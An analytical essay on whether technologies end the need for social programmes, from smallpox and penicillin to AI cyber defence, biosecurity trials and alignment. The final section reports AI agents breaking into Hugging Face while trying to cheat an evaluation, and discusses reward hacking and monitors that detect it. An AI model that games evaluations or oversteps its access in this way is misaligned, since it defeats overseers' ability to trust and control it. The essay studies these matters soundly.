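Smallpox comes closest to a case where a technology solved a problem and let a programme close for good. Tuberculosis comes next, but New York had to rebuild much of what it had closed. Every technology that worked also needed staff, money or rules to reach people. Even penicillin, which needs very little of these, helps a pregnant woman only if someone tests her.

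### Six conditions for displacement

Six features might explain why some technologies replaced a social programme and others did not, though each has exceptions: a clear causal mechanism, an outcome that is easy to measure, a benefit to the user, a target that does not adapt, little dependence on the weakest participant, and a delivery system that keeps running after the first success.

A clear mechanism makes it likely that a technology can solve a problem, but not that the solution will last. It helped against smallpox, where the vaccine protected nearly everyone who received it in time. The mechanism behind DDT was just as clear, but malaria returned to Sri Lanka after the spraying ended.

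Easy measurement looks like a more promising explanation, but it helps only if the measure tracks the harm itself and somebody keeps measuring after the figures look good. Sputum cultures settled the Madras trial, and air samples exposed illegal CFC-11. Every American state knew how many patients its mental hospitals had discharged, and the count kept improving while many of those patients went without care. Indian officials counted sterilisations just as carefully. Both counts measured what the programme did rather than the harm it was supposed to reduce. Thailand's malaria donors did track the harm, but they took a low infection rate as a reason to leave.

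People seldom need compulsion to accept something that plainly benefits them. Most syphilis patients had good reason to want penicillin, and Indian women had good reason to reject a badly fitted contraceptive loop. But some tuberculosis patients stopped treatment once they felt well, even though they had as much to gain as anyone, so the benefit probably has to be obvious when a person must act. A law can also create a benefit, as limits on CFCs did for buyers of substitutes.

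Technologies can succeed against opponents that adapt, but the worst opponent is one that can plan ahead and respond more cheaply than the defender can build. Soviet engineers planned to defeat missile defence before the United States had built any of it. Syphilis, by contrast, has never become resistant to penicillin. Tuberculosis bacteria do adapt, but combined drugs usually beat them, and researchers have blamed malaria's resurgences on weaker programmes far more often than on resistance. Health services have had more time to respond to microbes and mosquitoes, which helped when they used it.

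The most surprising result is that technology can succeed even when the outcome depends on the weakest participant. Tuberculosis fits the expected pattern, since each country could close its sanatoriums on its own, but smallpox had a severe weakest-link problem and is the clearest success of all. That dependence made the campaign harder, but it also gave rich countries a reason to help. Success seems to depend on whether anyone can raise the weakest participant's level of protection and has a reason to.

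Among the factors that may separate the successes from the failures, a lasting delivery system has the strongest evidence. Malaria, tuberculosis and congenital syphilis all came back after governments cut services, even though the technologies used against them still worked or had not yet clearly failed. *The social nature of technology fixes* (Hight and Norbisrath, 2021) describes a similar dependence on organisation outside medicine. In 1992 London's ambulance service introduced a computer dispatch system without proper testing or trained crews, and some dispatches took up to three hours. A later project succeeded after consulting dispatchers and crews from the start and trying out prototypes with them. It used different software, however, so organisation may not fully explain its success. India's smallpox campaign is a cleaner comparison because it improved greatly without a new vaccine.

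Smallpox also fits this last condition poorly, because governments could dismantle the delivery system once the virus stopped circulating. In some formerly malarial countries, better housing and health care made large-scale spraying unnecessary. Lasting systems can also do harm. Japan's leprosy sanatoriums and China's birth-control bureaucracy both helped prolong compulsion long after the original case for it had weakened.

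### Programmes with a second purpose

A seventh condition is that the programme exists only to deal with the problem the technology solves. The American Plan did not meet this condition, since it also policed women's conduct. East Germany is a useful check on this explanation because it had the same drug but a different political system.

According to *Policy Approaches Toward Combatting Venereal Diseases in the Soviet Occupation Zone* (Orzechowski, Woniak and colleagues, 2021), East Germany issued a new regulation in 1961, long after doctors had begun using penicillin, and kept it until 1990. A patient who refused treatment from a chosen doctor and then from an outpatient clinic could end up in a closed ward, but in practice officials often sent patients straight there. Women spent weeks in these wards, where staff made them clean, work and listen to political instruction meant to turn them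 into "socialist personalities". In 1968, doctors diagnosed a venereal disease in only 774 of the 2,763 girls and women committed, or 28%.

Poland copied much of the same Soviet model, but it rarely compelled people to have hospital treatment and is not known to have had closed wards like East Germany's. In 1977, Polish clinics forced 70,000 women suspected of prostitution to take tests and found disease in about 7%. That figure is weaker evidence of a hidden purpose than the East German one, because any screening programme tests many healthy people. Locking up healthy people for weeks is much harder to explain as disease control. Gonorrhoea also stayed common in East Germany until the late 1980s, and Orzechowski and colleagues conclude that the 1960s rules served more to punish unwanted behaviour than to stop infection.

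### What the technologies did to compulsion

Asking only whether a programme ended runs together four different outcomes:

1. The technology ends the need for compulsion. The smallpox vaccine eventually did this, and combined drugs did it for most tuberculosis patients.
2. It shortens or softens the compulsion. Penicillin helped to cut detention from months to weeks, and antipsychotic drugs reduced the use of restraints inside hospitals.
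3. It moves the compulsion elsewhere. Covid-19 vaccines let governments lift general restrictions and then impose narrower ones on people who refused vaccination. Some former mental patients ended up in secure nursing homes or in jail.
4. It supplies new means of compulsion. Vasectomy did this for American eugenicists, and the IUD for Chinese officials.

One technology can have several of these effects. Victorian Britain prosecuted parents who refused to have their children vaccinated against smallpox, a century before the vaccine made vaccination unnecessary. Tuberculosis drugs freed most patients from isolation, and later led New York to detain a few until they finished their treatment. CFC substitutes don't fit any of the four well, because they led to stricter rules that were beneficial.

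The third outcome can look like the first because the original institution does empty. Hight and Norbisrath give a physical example from a Montana copper smelter that was poisoning cattle with arsenic. In 1923 its owner installed a device that cut the arsenic leaving the chimney by about two-thirds. The company sold some of the captured arsenic to insecticide makers and left much of the rest on the site. When the plant closed in 1981, more than 250,000 cubic yards of arsenic dust remained there, and in 1987 the government relocated the residents of a nearby community. Anyone who measured only the chimney emissions would have judged the device a success.

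van Kempen, de Vries and de Graeff, in *The Moral (Un)Desirability of New Biomedical Technologies as Potential Techno‐Fixes*, propose two questions that would help here. They ask whether a fix silences or highlights the social problem behind a condition, and whether it hinders or supports social solutions. Chlorpromazine did badly on both counts, since the belief that drugs had solved the problem made it easier to discharge patients without arranging care. India's loop campaign did worse, because the government took maternal health away from the staff who were supposed to promote the device.

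### How well the Sarewitz–Nelson rules predict

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules ask for a technology that embodies the cause and effect, clear criteria of success, and an existing technical core to improve. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that the rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Volta invented the electric battery with no theory behind it and no standard core to build on. They recommend using the rules to screen out poor prospects, and turn them into a score. Experts rate how well a technology meets each rule, from 0 to 1, and a cautious decision-maker converts each rating *p* into a level of confidence:

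g(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The overall score is the cube root of the three results multiplied together:

score = [g(p₁) × g(p₂) × g(p₃)]^(1/3)

Almudi and colleagues rate low as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8, and treat a score of 0.5 as the minimum for support. Their formula multiplies the ratings, so complete failure on one rule brings the whole score to zero, which they call the veto axiom. Their own example of Volta's battery is a problem for this axiom, because the battery would have scored close to zero.

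The scores below are rough judgements of how a well-informed person might have rated each technology at the time. Reasonable people could disagree with several of them.

| Technology and problem | Cause and effect | Clear criteria | Existing core | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin, syphilis | High | High | High | 0.90 | Large fall |
| Combined drugs, tuberculosis | Medium | High | High | 0.74 | Cured most patients who finished |
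| Vaccine, smallpox | High | High | High | 0.90 | Eradication |
| DDT, malaria | High | High | High | 0.90 | Large fall, then return |
| Vaccines, Covid-19 | High | High | Medium | 0.74 | Many fewer deaths |
| IUD, India's population growth | Medium | High | Medium | 0.61 | Little effect |
| Antipsychotics, severe mental illness | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.30 | Partial relief |
| SDI, nuclear attack | Low | Low | Low | 0.10 | No working system |
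| CFC substitutes, ozone loss | High | High | Medium | 0.74 | Slow recovery |

The rules work well in the extreme cases. Anyone applying them would have backed the smallpox vaccine and warned against SDI. They fail worst on DDT, because they leave out what happens when the work stops. They also give the right answer on CFC substitutes, but they omit the incentives that determined when DuPont did its research.

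The IUD's score depends heavily on a single judgement about why Indian couples had many children. Someone who thought it was because they lacked contraception might rate the device medium on cause and effect, giving a score of 0.61. If they thought instead that most couples wanted large families, they would rate it low, and the score would drop to 0.36, well below the threshold.

A larger problem is that the score rates a technology against a particular problem, but officials may be running the programme for some other reason. Penicillin scores 0.90 against syphilis, but against the "problem" of women's sexual conduct it would score zero on cause and effect, and so zero overall. The rules can help forecast whether a disease will decline, but anyone forecasting the end of a programme first has to find out what the programme is for.

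Hindsight makes all these scores look better than they should. That includes the first test by Almudi and colleagues, which gave synthetic dyes 0.90 and natural dyes 0.18 when everyone already knew which had won. Their second test was a forecast of five ways to store electricity on a large scale, and batteries came first, with exactly 0.5. But they doubted that any of the five would solve the problem within a reasonable time, and thought that building enough batteries was physically unfeasible. Power companies have since installed huge numbers of them. The method ranked the right candidate first, but Almudi and colleagues were too pessimistic about it, much as Sarewitz and Nelson had been about low-emission energy.

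### Against blanket criticism

Many critics use "technological fix" as a term of abuse. In *Technological Remedies for Social Problems*, Sætra and Selinger (2024) argue that anyone who rules out success in advance makes three mistakes: treating past failures as proof that every future fix must fail, assuming that everyone will expect the same consequences and value them equally, and forgetting how hard it is to change people's behaviour quickly.

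The historical record supports defenders of technological fixes on all three points. The eradication of smallpox refutes the claim that fixes never last. A woman who wants an IUD and a critic who sees it as an instrument of population control may both be reasonable. Penicillin did far more against syphilis in ten years than decades of arrests meant to change behaviour. This record supports developing and using a technology, but not closing a programme before anyone knows whether the technology can do the job.

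Sætra and Selinger also define a techno-fix as a remedy that needs only minimal political power or economic incentives to change individual behaviour, and no change in social norms. The definition is clear and does not presuppose the results. But using it to pick cases would exclude the smallpox vaccine during the period when parents faced prosecution for not vaccinating their children, and probably Covid-19 vaccines in countries with strict passes. The remaining fixes would appear to need little government only because the definition had excluded those that needed more.

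Hight and Norbisrath argue that technological fixes are value neutral, so failures come from how people use them and what they expect of them. This mostly holds for penicillin and DDT, but not for the stringless steel IUD that China used, because its design made removal difficult.

### How far to trust these cases

These eight cases include failures to allow a comparison, so their success rate does not show how often technology displaces programmes in general. A list of famous examples would be even less reliable. As an invented example, say 20 out of 100 promising technologies displace a programme. If historians remember half the successes and a tenth of the failures, the remembered cases will consist of ten successes and eight failures, a success rate of 56% when the true rate is 20%.

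Far more people remember the pandemic's vaccines than its contact-tracing apps. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* examines the Dutch app as a case of "technosolutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones.

Six of the eight cases are also medical, and medicine is unusually well suited to technological solutions. A drug works much the same way in Madras and New York, and doctors can test it in a trial. According to ASU News, Sarewitz and Nelson think progress becomes far harder when knowledge has to work through training, incentives, organisations or policy. The two non-medical cases, missile defence and CFC substitutes, both depended heavily on what other governments and companies did.

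People also tend to give technology too much credit for outcomes that had several causes. A drug has an inventor and a date, whereas budgets, court rulings and attitudes change gradually. Mary Lasker, for example, credited research with emptying New York's mental hospitals.

Some biases make the record understate displacement. Hight and Norbisrath count eyeglasses as a technological fix, but they work so well that hardly anyone thinks of them as one. Other technologies may have prevented a coercive programme from ever starting, and these leave almost no trace in a history of programmes. On balance, the record probably still overstates displacement for anyone judging a promising technology before the results are in, because abandoned technologies are so easy to forget. This is only a best guess, since nobody has measured the size of either bias.

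A fair sample would start with programmes instead of technologies. A researcher could list every national law that allowed compulsory treatment or isolation in 1940, decide in advance what would count as an ending, and follow each law for fifty years. The list would have to include programmes for which no technology ever arrived, since a programme can shrink without one, as the American Plan did in the 1920s. Comparing countries that had the same drug, such as East Germany and Poland, would help separate the drug's effect from that of politics. Counting programmes would also take care. Stern traces the American Plan to earlier schemes in cities such as New York and San Francisco, whose organisers went on to federal posts, so it could count as one programme or dozens.

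Weinberg's 1966 essay provides a crude sample of technological fixes chosen before their results were known. Safer cars needed laws, the hydrogen bomb needed arms control, the IUD did little in India, and desalination spread later than he expected, mostly without nuclear reactors. None of the four has clearly let a government close a programme for good. That is a poor result given that Weinberg was an optimist and picked the examples himself, though four examples from one man cannot establish a success rate.

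Sætra and Selinger published a newer list in 2024: carbon capture, electric vehicles, nuclear power, robots to help care for old people, and diabetes drugs used to treat obesity. They chose these to illustrate a definition, not to make forecasts, but most of the results were not yet known. In twenty years, researchers could check how each technology turned out and which laws and services it needed.

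## Will more capable AI make governance unnecessary?

People who expect AI to make governance unnecessary usually rely on one of three claims: AI will solve the problems rules now deal with, such as disease or insecure software; it will defend people against the dangers AI creates; or it will make governing itself cheap. Evidence for one claim is often irrelevant to the others. For example, a cure for cancer would not stop anyone from using AI to break into a hospital's computers.

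Accelerationists, who want faster technological progress and mostly oppose regulating it, make the boldest claims. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen gave vaccines as the answer to pandemics and the Green Revolution as the answer to starvation. He wrote that, given any real problem, "we can invent technology that will solve it". He also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths.

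Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied the same year in *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that fear of progress can do great harm, citing India's forced sterilisations and China's one-child policy, but he made an exception for AI, which he thought fundamentally different from other technology. His two examples are good reason to worry about governments that panic, but they are weaker evidence against rules for advanced AI, since most of those rules apply to a few companies and not to the private decisions of millions of families.

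### Solving the problems that rules deal with

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guessed that they could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. The results might include reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, at least 95% less cancer, and cures for most mental illness.

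Amodei's argument starts from how biology advances. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing, drives perhaps half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and many could have come years earlier, which suggests that talent is scarcer than money or equipment. More talent could therefore speed up discoveries tenfold. He doubts a hundredfold gain, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

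This is a reasonable guess about invention, but new treatments don't always reach the people who need them. Babies are still born with syphilis more than eighty years after penicillin was introduced. Amodei thinks new medicines reach people more reliably than most technologies do, but accepts that whether diseases are eradicated worldwide will depend on poverty and inequality.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delivery to be slow almost everywhere. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. Factory owners took nearly forty years to benefit much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly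 on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict sepsis before anyone suspects it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. That figure is out of date because people use AI far more now, but the point about hospitals probably still holds.

If Amodei is right anyway, a cure could end a disease programme, as the smallpox vaccine did, and AI that wrote flawless software might make some security rules pointless. The reasons for governing AI would remain. Amodei does not claim that governance will become unnecessary. He calls the risks of AI "the only thing standing between us and" a very good future, and wants democracies to block their adversaries' access to advanced chips, which would itself take a demanding programme.

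### Defending against the dangers AI creates

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without handing power to a central authority. His main example is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Air filters in most buildings remove much of the virus, and pocket testers detect it and signal when to wear a mask or stay at home. About 60% of people comply, and the epidemic dies out without a lockdown.

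A disease can be eradicated only if each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each case would otherwise cause four more, that filters in every building block half of transmission, and that 60% of people follow the advice, which blocks 60% of the rest. Each case then causes 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 new ones, and the epidemic shrinks. If only half the buildings have filters, each case causes 4 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the epidemic grows. Filters are a good technological fix in Weinberg's sense because they work without anyone's attention, but somebody has to pay for them in schools and bus stations, even in years without a pandemic.

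Buterin, a leading advocate of defensive technology, also considers what to do if dangerous AI is only a few years away. He was most persuaded by the criticism that defenders "can't just accelerate the good" and must slow down the bad as well. He therefore supports legal liability for harm, mainly for the people who use AI but also for companies that build or supply it, and perhaps for owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want one of the most drastic forms of AI governance yet proposed, the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly permit.

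In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason why more advanced technology might require stronger governance. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. If nuclear bombs had been easy to make at home, for instance, no city would have been safe for long. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a point where devastation is extremely likely unless the world has much stronger policing and global governance than it has now.

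A simple formula shows why good defences might not be enough:

expected successful attacks = people able to attack × share who try × chance of success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten million people are able to carry out an attack, one in a million of them tries, and half of the attempts succeed. There would be five successful attacks. Defences that stop 90% of these would reduce the expected number to 0.5, which still leaves about a 40% chance of at least one. If rules also limit the capability to 100,000 people, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Whether the rules are worth having depends on how much damage one attack can do, because society can tolerate a 40% chance of an expensive computer failure but not a 40% chance of an engineered pandemic.

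Nobody knows whether Bostrom's urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and his remedies are frightening too. He explores one called a "freedom tag", a device everyone would wear that would send video and sound to a computer for constant checking. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the central authority. That is a strong objection to the tag, but it does not show that defence will always be possible without one.

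Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic measures for different reasons. Their essay opposes *nonproliferation*, meaning the use of licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models to limit who can have powerful AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, they point out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known. One discovery that made training much cheaper could make the controls ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

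Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, transparency requirements for developers, and money to secure hospitals and power grids. Almost all of this is governance or needs it, as they acknowledge fairly openly. They think governments have neglected resilience because it takes laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, while a president alone can order restrictions on a few companies. Sri Lanka's malaria service suggests that people also stop paying for this kind of work when nothing seems to be going wrong.

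*AI is not normal technology* reaches a similar policy from the opposite premise. It argues that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it resembles earlier technologies, and that because AI is abnormal, the West must not slow its own defences. People who disagree about whether AI is a normal technology can evidently agree that defence deserves more effort, though they still have to find out how well it works.

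### Software flaws and the time to fix them

Some of the best evidence that AI can favour defenders comes from the browser Firefox. In early 2026 the model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in it within two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them severe and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic, the model's developer. Mozilla then received access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

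Software companies had long thought it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw, and had tried instead to make attacks expensive. Mozilla became more hopeful, writing in a passage quoted in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." A program has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who removes them faster than programmers add new ones could in principle remove almost all of them.

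Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet defenders gained more from them, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. This is a useful precedent, but an attacker also has to turn a flaw into an *exploit*, a working method of attack. That step used to need rare expertise, and the older tools did not remove that need. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in building exploits.

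Mythos Preview is a closed model, so its developer can monitor users and cut off access, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that a safety group gave it. Defenders therefore have to prepare in roughly the time it takes open-weight models to catch up.

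Two estimates put that delay at about half a year. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months that summer for GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the gap did not necessarily widen after the summer.

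Half a year is a small lead when the technology changes so fast. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports research finding that the length of hacking tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a lead of six to seven months means the best closed models can handle tasks only 2.1 to 2.3 times as long.

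Many organisations install fixes slowly. In 2024, Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already known to be using. About 8% were still unfixed after a year. Suppose software makers spend the first two months after a closed model appears finding flaws and writing fixes, and an open-weight model catches up after six and a half months. Users would have four and a half months to install the fixes. If they fixed half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, about 18% would still be unfixed when the open-weight model caught up. The real share would probably be higher, because the last flaws take longest to fix.

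Even this estimate may overstate defenders' advantage. Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and the code can reveal the flaw. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the updates shipped, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic also found that AI greatly shortens the time between a published fix and an attack. Once a fix has exposed a flaw, the half-year lead is irrelevant, and defenders may have only days. Each of those hundreds of Firefox repairs could therefore also have helped an attacker.

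Z.ai itself recognised the danger of releasing GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. This was responsible, but organisations take about four times that long to fix half of their most urgent flaws. The delay was also voluntary, so another company could skip it.

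Software defence still has a better chance than missile defence of passing Nitze's cost test. One fix can protect every user who installs it, and the attacker then has to find another flaw. The advantage is largest for products like Firefox, which has professional staff and automatic updates. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, many of which have no such staff or updates. Attackers can use a new model against them immediately, without a procurement process or staff training. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their warning as an admission that governments can no longer confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

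### What a laboratory trial found about biology

In biology, the fear is that AI could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a stand-in virus of a kind that doctors use in gene therapy. The study randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

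Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group got further through nearly every procedure. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

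The result is reassuring about those models, but less so than the headline figures suggest. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and gave participants only four hours of training in using AI.

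Most importantly, the trial cannot show what later models do. Participants mostly used models that were already well behind the leading ones by the end of 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would help, but eight weeks of laboratory work plus months of analysis is slow compared with the pace of new releases.

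Results differ in computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on one long virology exercise. AI seems to have done more to make up for a lack of knowledge than for a lack of hands-on skill. It is hard to say how long the lack of hands-on skill will remain a barrier, so it would be unwise for policy to depend on it.

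Kapoor and Narayanan would put defences at the later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. Both would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen orders, and suppliers that do screen bear a cost that the others avoid. The obvious remedy is a law that binds every supplier, backed by agreement between countries. AI could make such a law more useful by making screening more accurate.

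### Using AI to govern

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists tools that could help people reach agreements and keep them. A negotiating system might search through far more deals than diplomats can, and process each side's secrets without revealing them. AI systems might also check compliance, acting as "arms inspectors who could be trusted not to leak sensitive information". These tools are attractive partly because a single company or charity can start building them, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires many parties to agree.

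Such tools would help verify AI agreements, roughly as satellites helped verify nuclear ones. Easier verification could lead to more treaties, but it would not replace them, since an inspector needs a treaty to grant the right of entry and set the limit to check against. Both sides would also have to trust the AI inspector, which depends partly on how well anyone can align it.

Amodei hopes for something similar inside countries. He thinks AI could help courts apply vague legal standards more consistently and help people claim all the public services they are legally entitled to. He does not propose replacing judges, and he admits these ideas may be "unrealistically utopian". The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are more doubtful. The summary of their essay in the Knight Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* collection states that artificial general intelligence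 "does not hold out the promise of truly post-human bureaucracy". Much of government consists of deciding between people who want different things, and faster paperwork does not resolve their disagreements.

If AI makes governing cheaper, governments could do more of it. If an inspection costs 90% less and officials carry out twenty times as many, total spending doubles. Some of those inspections would be worthwhile, such as tests of models that nobody now has the staff to examine. Others could be oppressive. Bostrom's freedom tags would once have needed a huge number of people to watch the recordings, but AI could do most of that work. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. Amodei expects AI to improve propaganda and surveillance, and sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace by itself. The IUD is a precedent,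 as it served both women and the officials who controlled them.

### Where the historical comparison breaks down

The table applies the conditions from the historical cases to each claim. The entries are judgements, and some could change quickly.

| Condition for replacing a programme | AI solves older problems | AI defends against AI | AI makes governing cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mechanism | Often, in medicine | Yes for known software flaws, less so for new kinds of attack | Yes for checking facts, no for settling disputes |
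| Outcome easy to measure | Yes for most diseases | Poorly, since rare disasters leave few data | Cost is easy, fairness is hard |
| Obvious benefit to the user | Usually | Often not until after an attack | Not always for the people under inspection |
| No adaptive opponent | Sometimes | No | No, since people learn to evade checks |
| Weakest participant matters little | Often | No | No, for international agreements |
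| Delivery continues after success | Needs health services | Needs updates, screening and steady funding | Needs agencies and courts |
| Programme has no other purpose | Varies | No | No |

The claim that AI will solve older problems meets the most conditions, but it concerns programmes other than AI governance. The claim about defence matters most, but it meets few of the conditions. The condition in the last row is especially hard to meet because AI governance has several purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor list discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power among the harms they expect even if AI never causes a catastrophe. Even perfect defences against hackers and viruses would not remove the need for rules on these harms.

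History is a poor guide to AI because in most of the cases the technology that reduced the danger did not also increase it. Penicillin did not make syphilis more contagious, and better wheat did not worsen hunger. Progress in AI improves both defence and attack, often through the same model. Because the danger grows as the technology improves, a government cannot wait for the technology to overtake the danger, as the governments that locked down in 2020 waited for a vaccine. Missile defence is the closest parallel, because the rockets and electronics it depended on also served the attacker, and it is the least successful case.

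The other difference is that AI changes faster. The smallpox virus stayed much the same over the 180 years of vaccination, so health officials could learn from their mistakes, but an evaluation of an AI model may be out of date within months. Defenders can benefit from this speed too, since they no longer have to wait decades for a better tool. Mozilla did more in one month than in the previous fourteen. The advantage goes to whoever uses a new model first, and large public institutions seldom start using one on the day it is released.

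Rapid change is also a problem for people who want strong rules. Buterin points out that a 2024 California bill aimed its safety requirements at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model about as good as the leading ones for a reported $6 million. A fixed threshold can therefore fail much as a fixed defence can. Regular expert reviews like those of the Montreal Protocol would help, though AI rules would need them far more often.

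## Will alignment techniques make governance unnecessary?

The defences that Buterin and others propose deal mostly with people who misuse AI, whereas alignment deals with AI systems that act against the wishes of the people who build or use them. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI *agents* (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. If researchers could reliably prevent such behaviour, one of the main reasons for governing AI would disappear.

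### The case for relying on alignment

A misaligned AI system is usually a bad product. A company that uses an agent to write software does not want it to delete files or fake test results, so developers have a commercial reason to improve alignment even if no law requires it.

This has happened before. Early language models tended to continue a piece of text instead of doing what the user asked. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers. People preferred the resulting small model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Other developers soon adopted similar methods because customers wanted assistants that followed instructions.

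Some safety techniques are also becoming cheap. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, built small detectors that use a model's internal activity to detect *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire reports that the detectors work in real time and on a large scale. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so Weinberg's condition that few people should have to decide also seems to hold. If alignment stays cheap, works reliably and improves the product, a law requiring it would add little except paperwork.

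Customers notice some failures much more than others, which weakens this case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $50 million and prevents a 1% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, of which the company would bear only $2 billion. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to the world but only $20 million to the company, which would lose money by adopting it. Developers fix frequent small failures because these annoy customers. Commercial pressure is weakest for rare disasters, where alignment matters most, because they mostly harm people who aren't customers.

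### Casper's essay and the replies to it

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Casper argues more broadly that alignment could be enough only if no catastrophe arose from the combined effects of many systems and the people who control AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. If powerful AI spreads, as earlier technologies did, some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

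Casper compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have nearly solved what he calls the "nuclear alignment" problem, since reactors make electricity and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to, but the danger of nuclear war remains. He adds that better alignment can increase risk, because it speeds up development and makes AI more useful to people with bad aims. He would put more effort into government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters. The comparison works well for misuse but less well for accidents, because a bomb cannot pursue a goal of its own, which made "nuclear alignment" a much easier problem.

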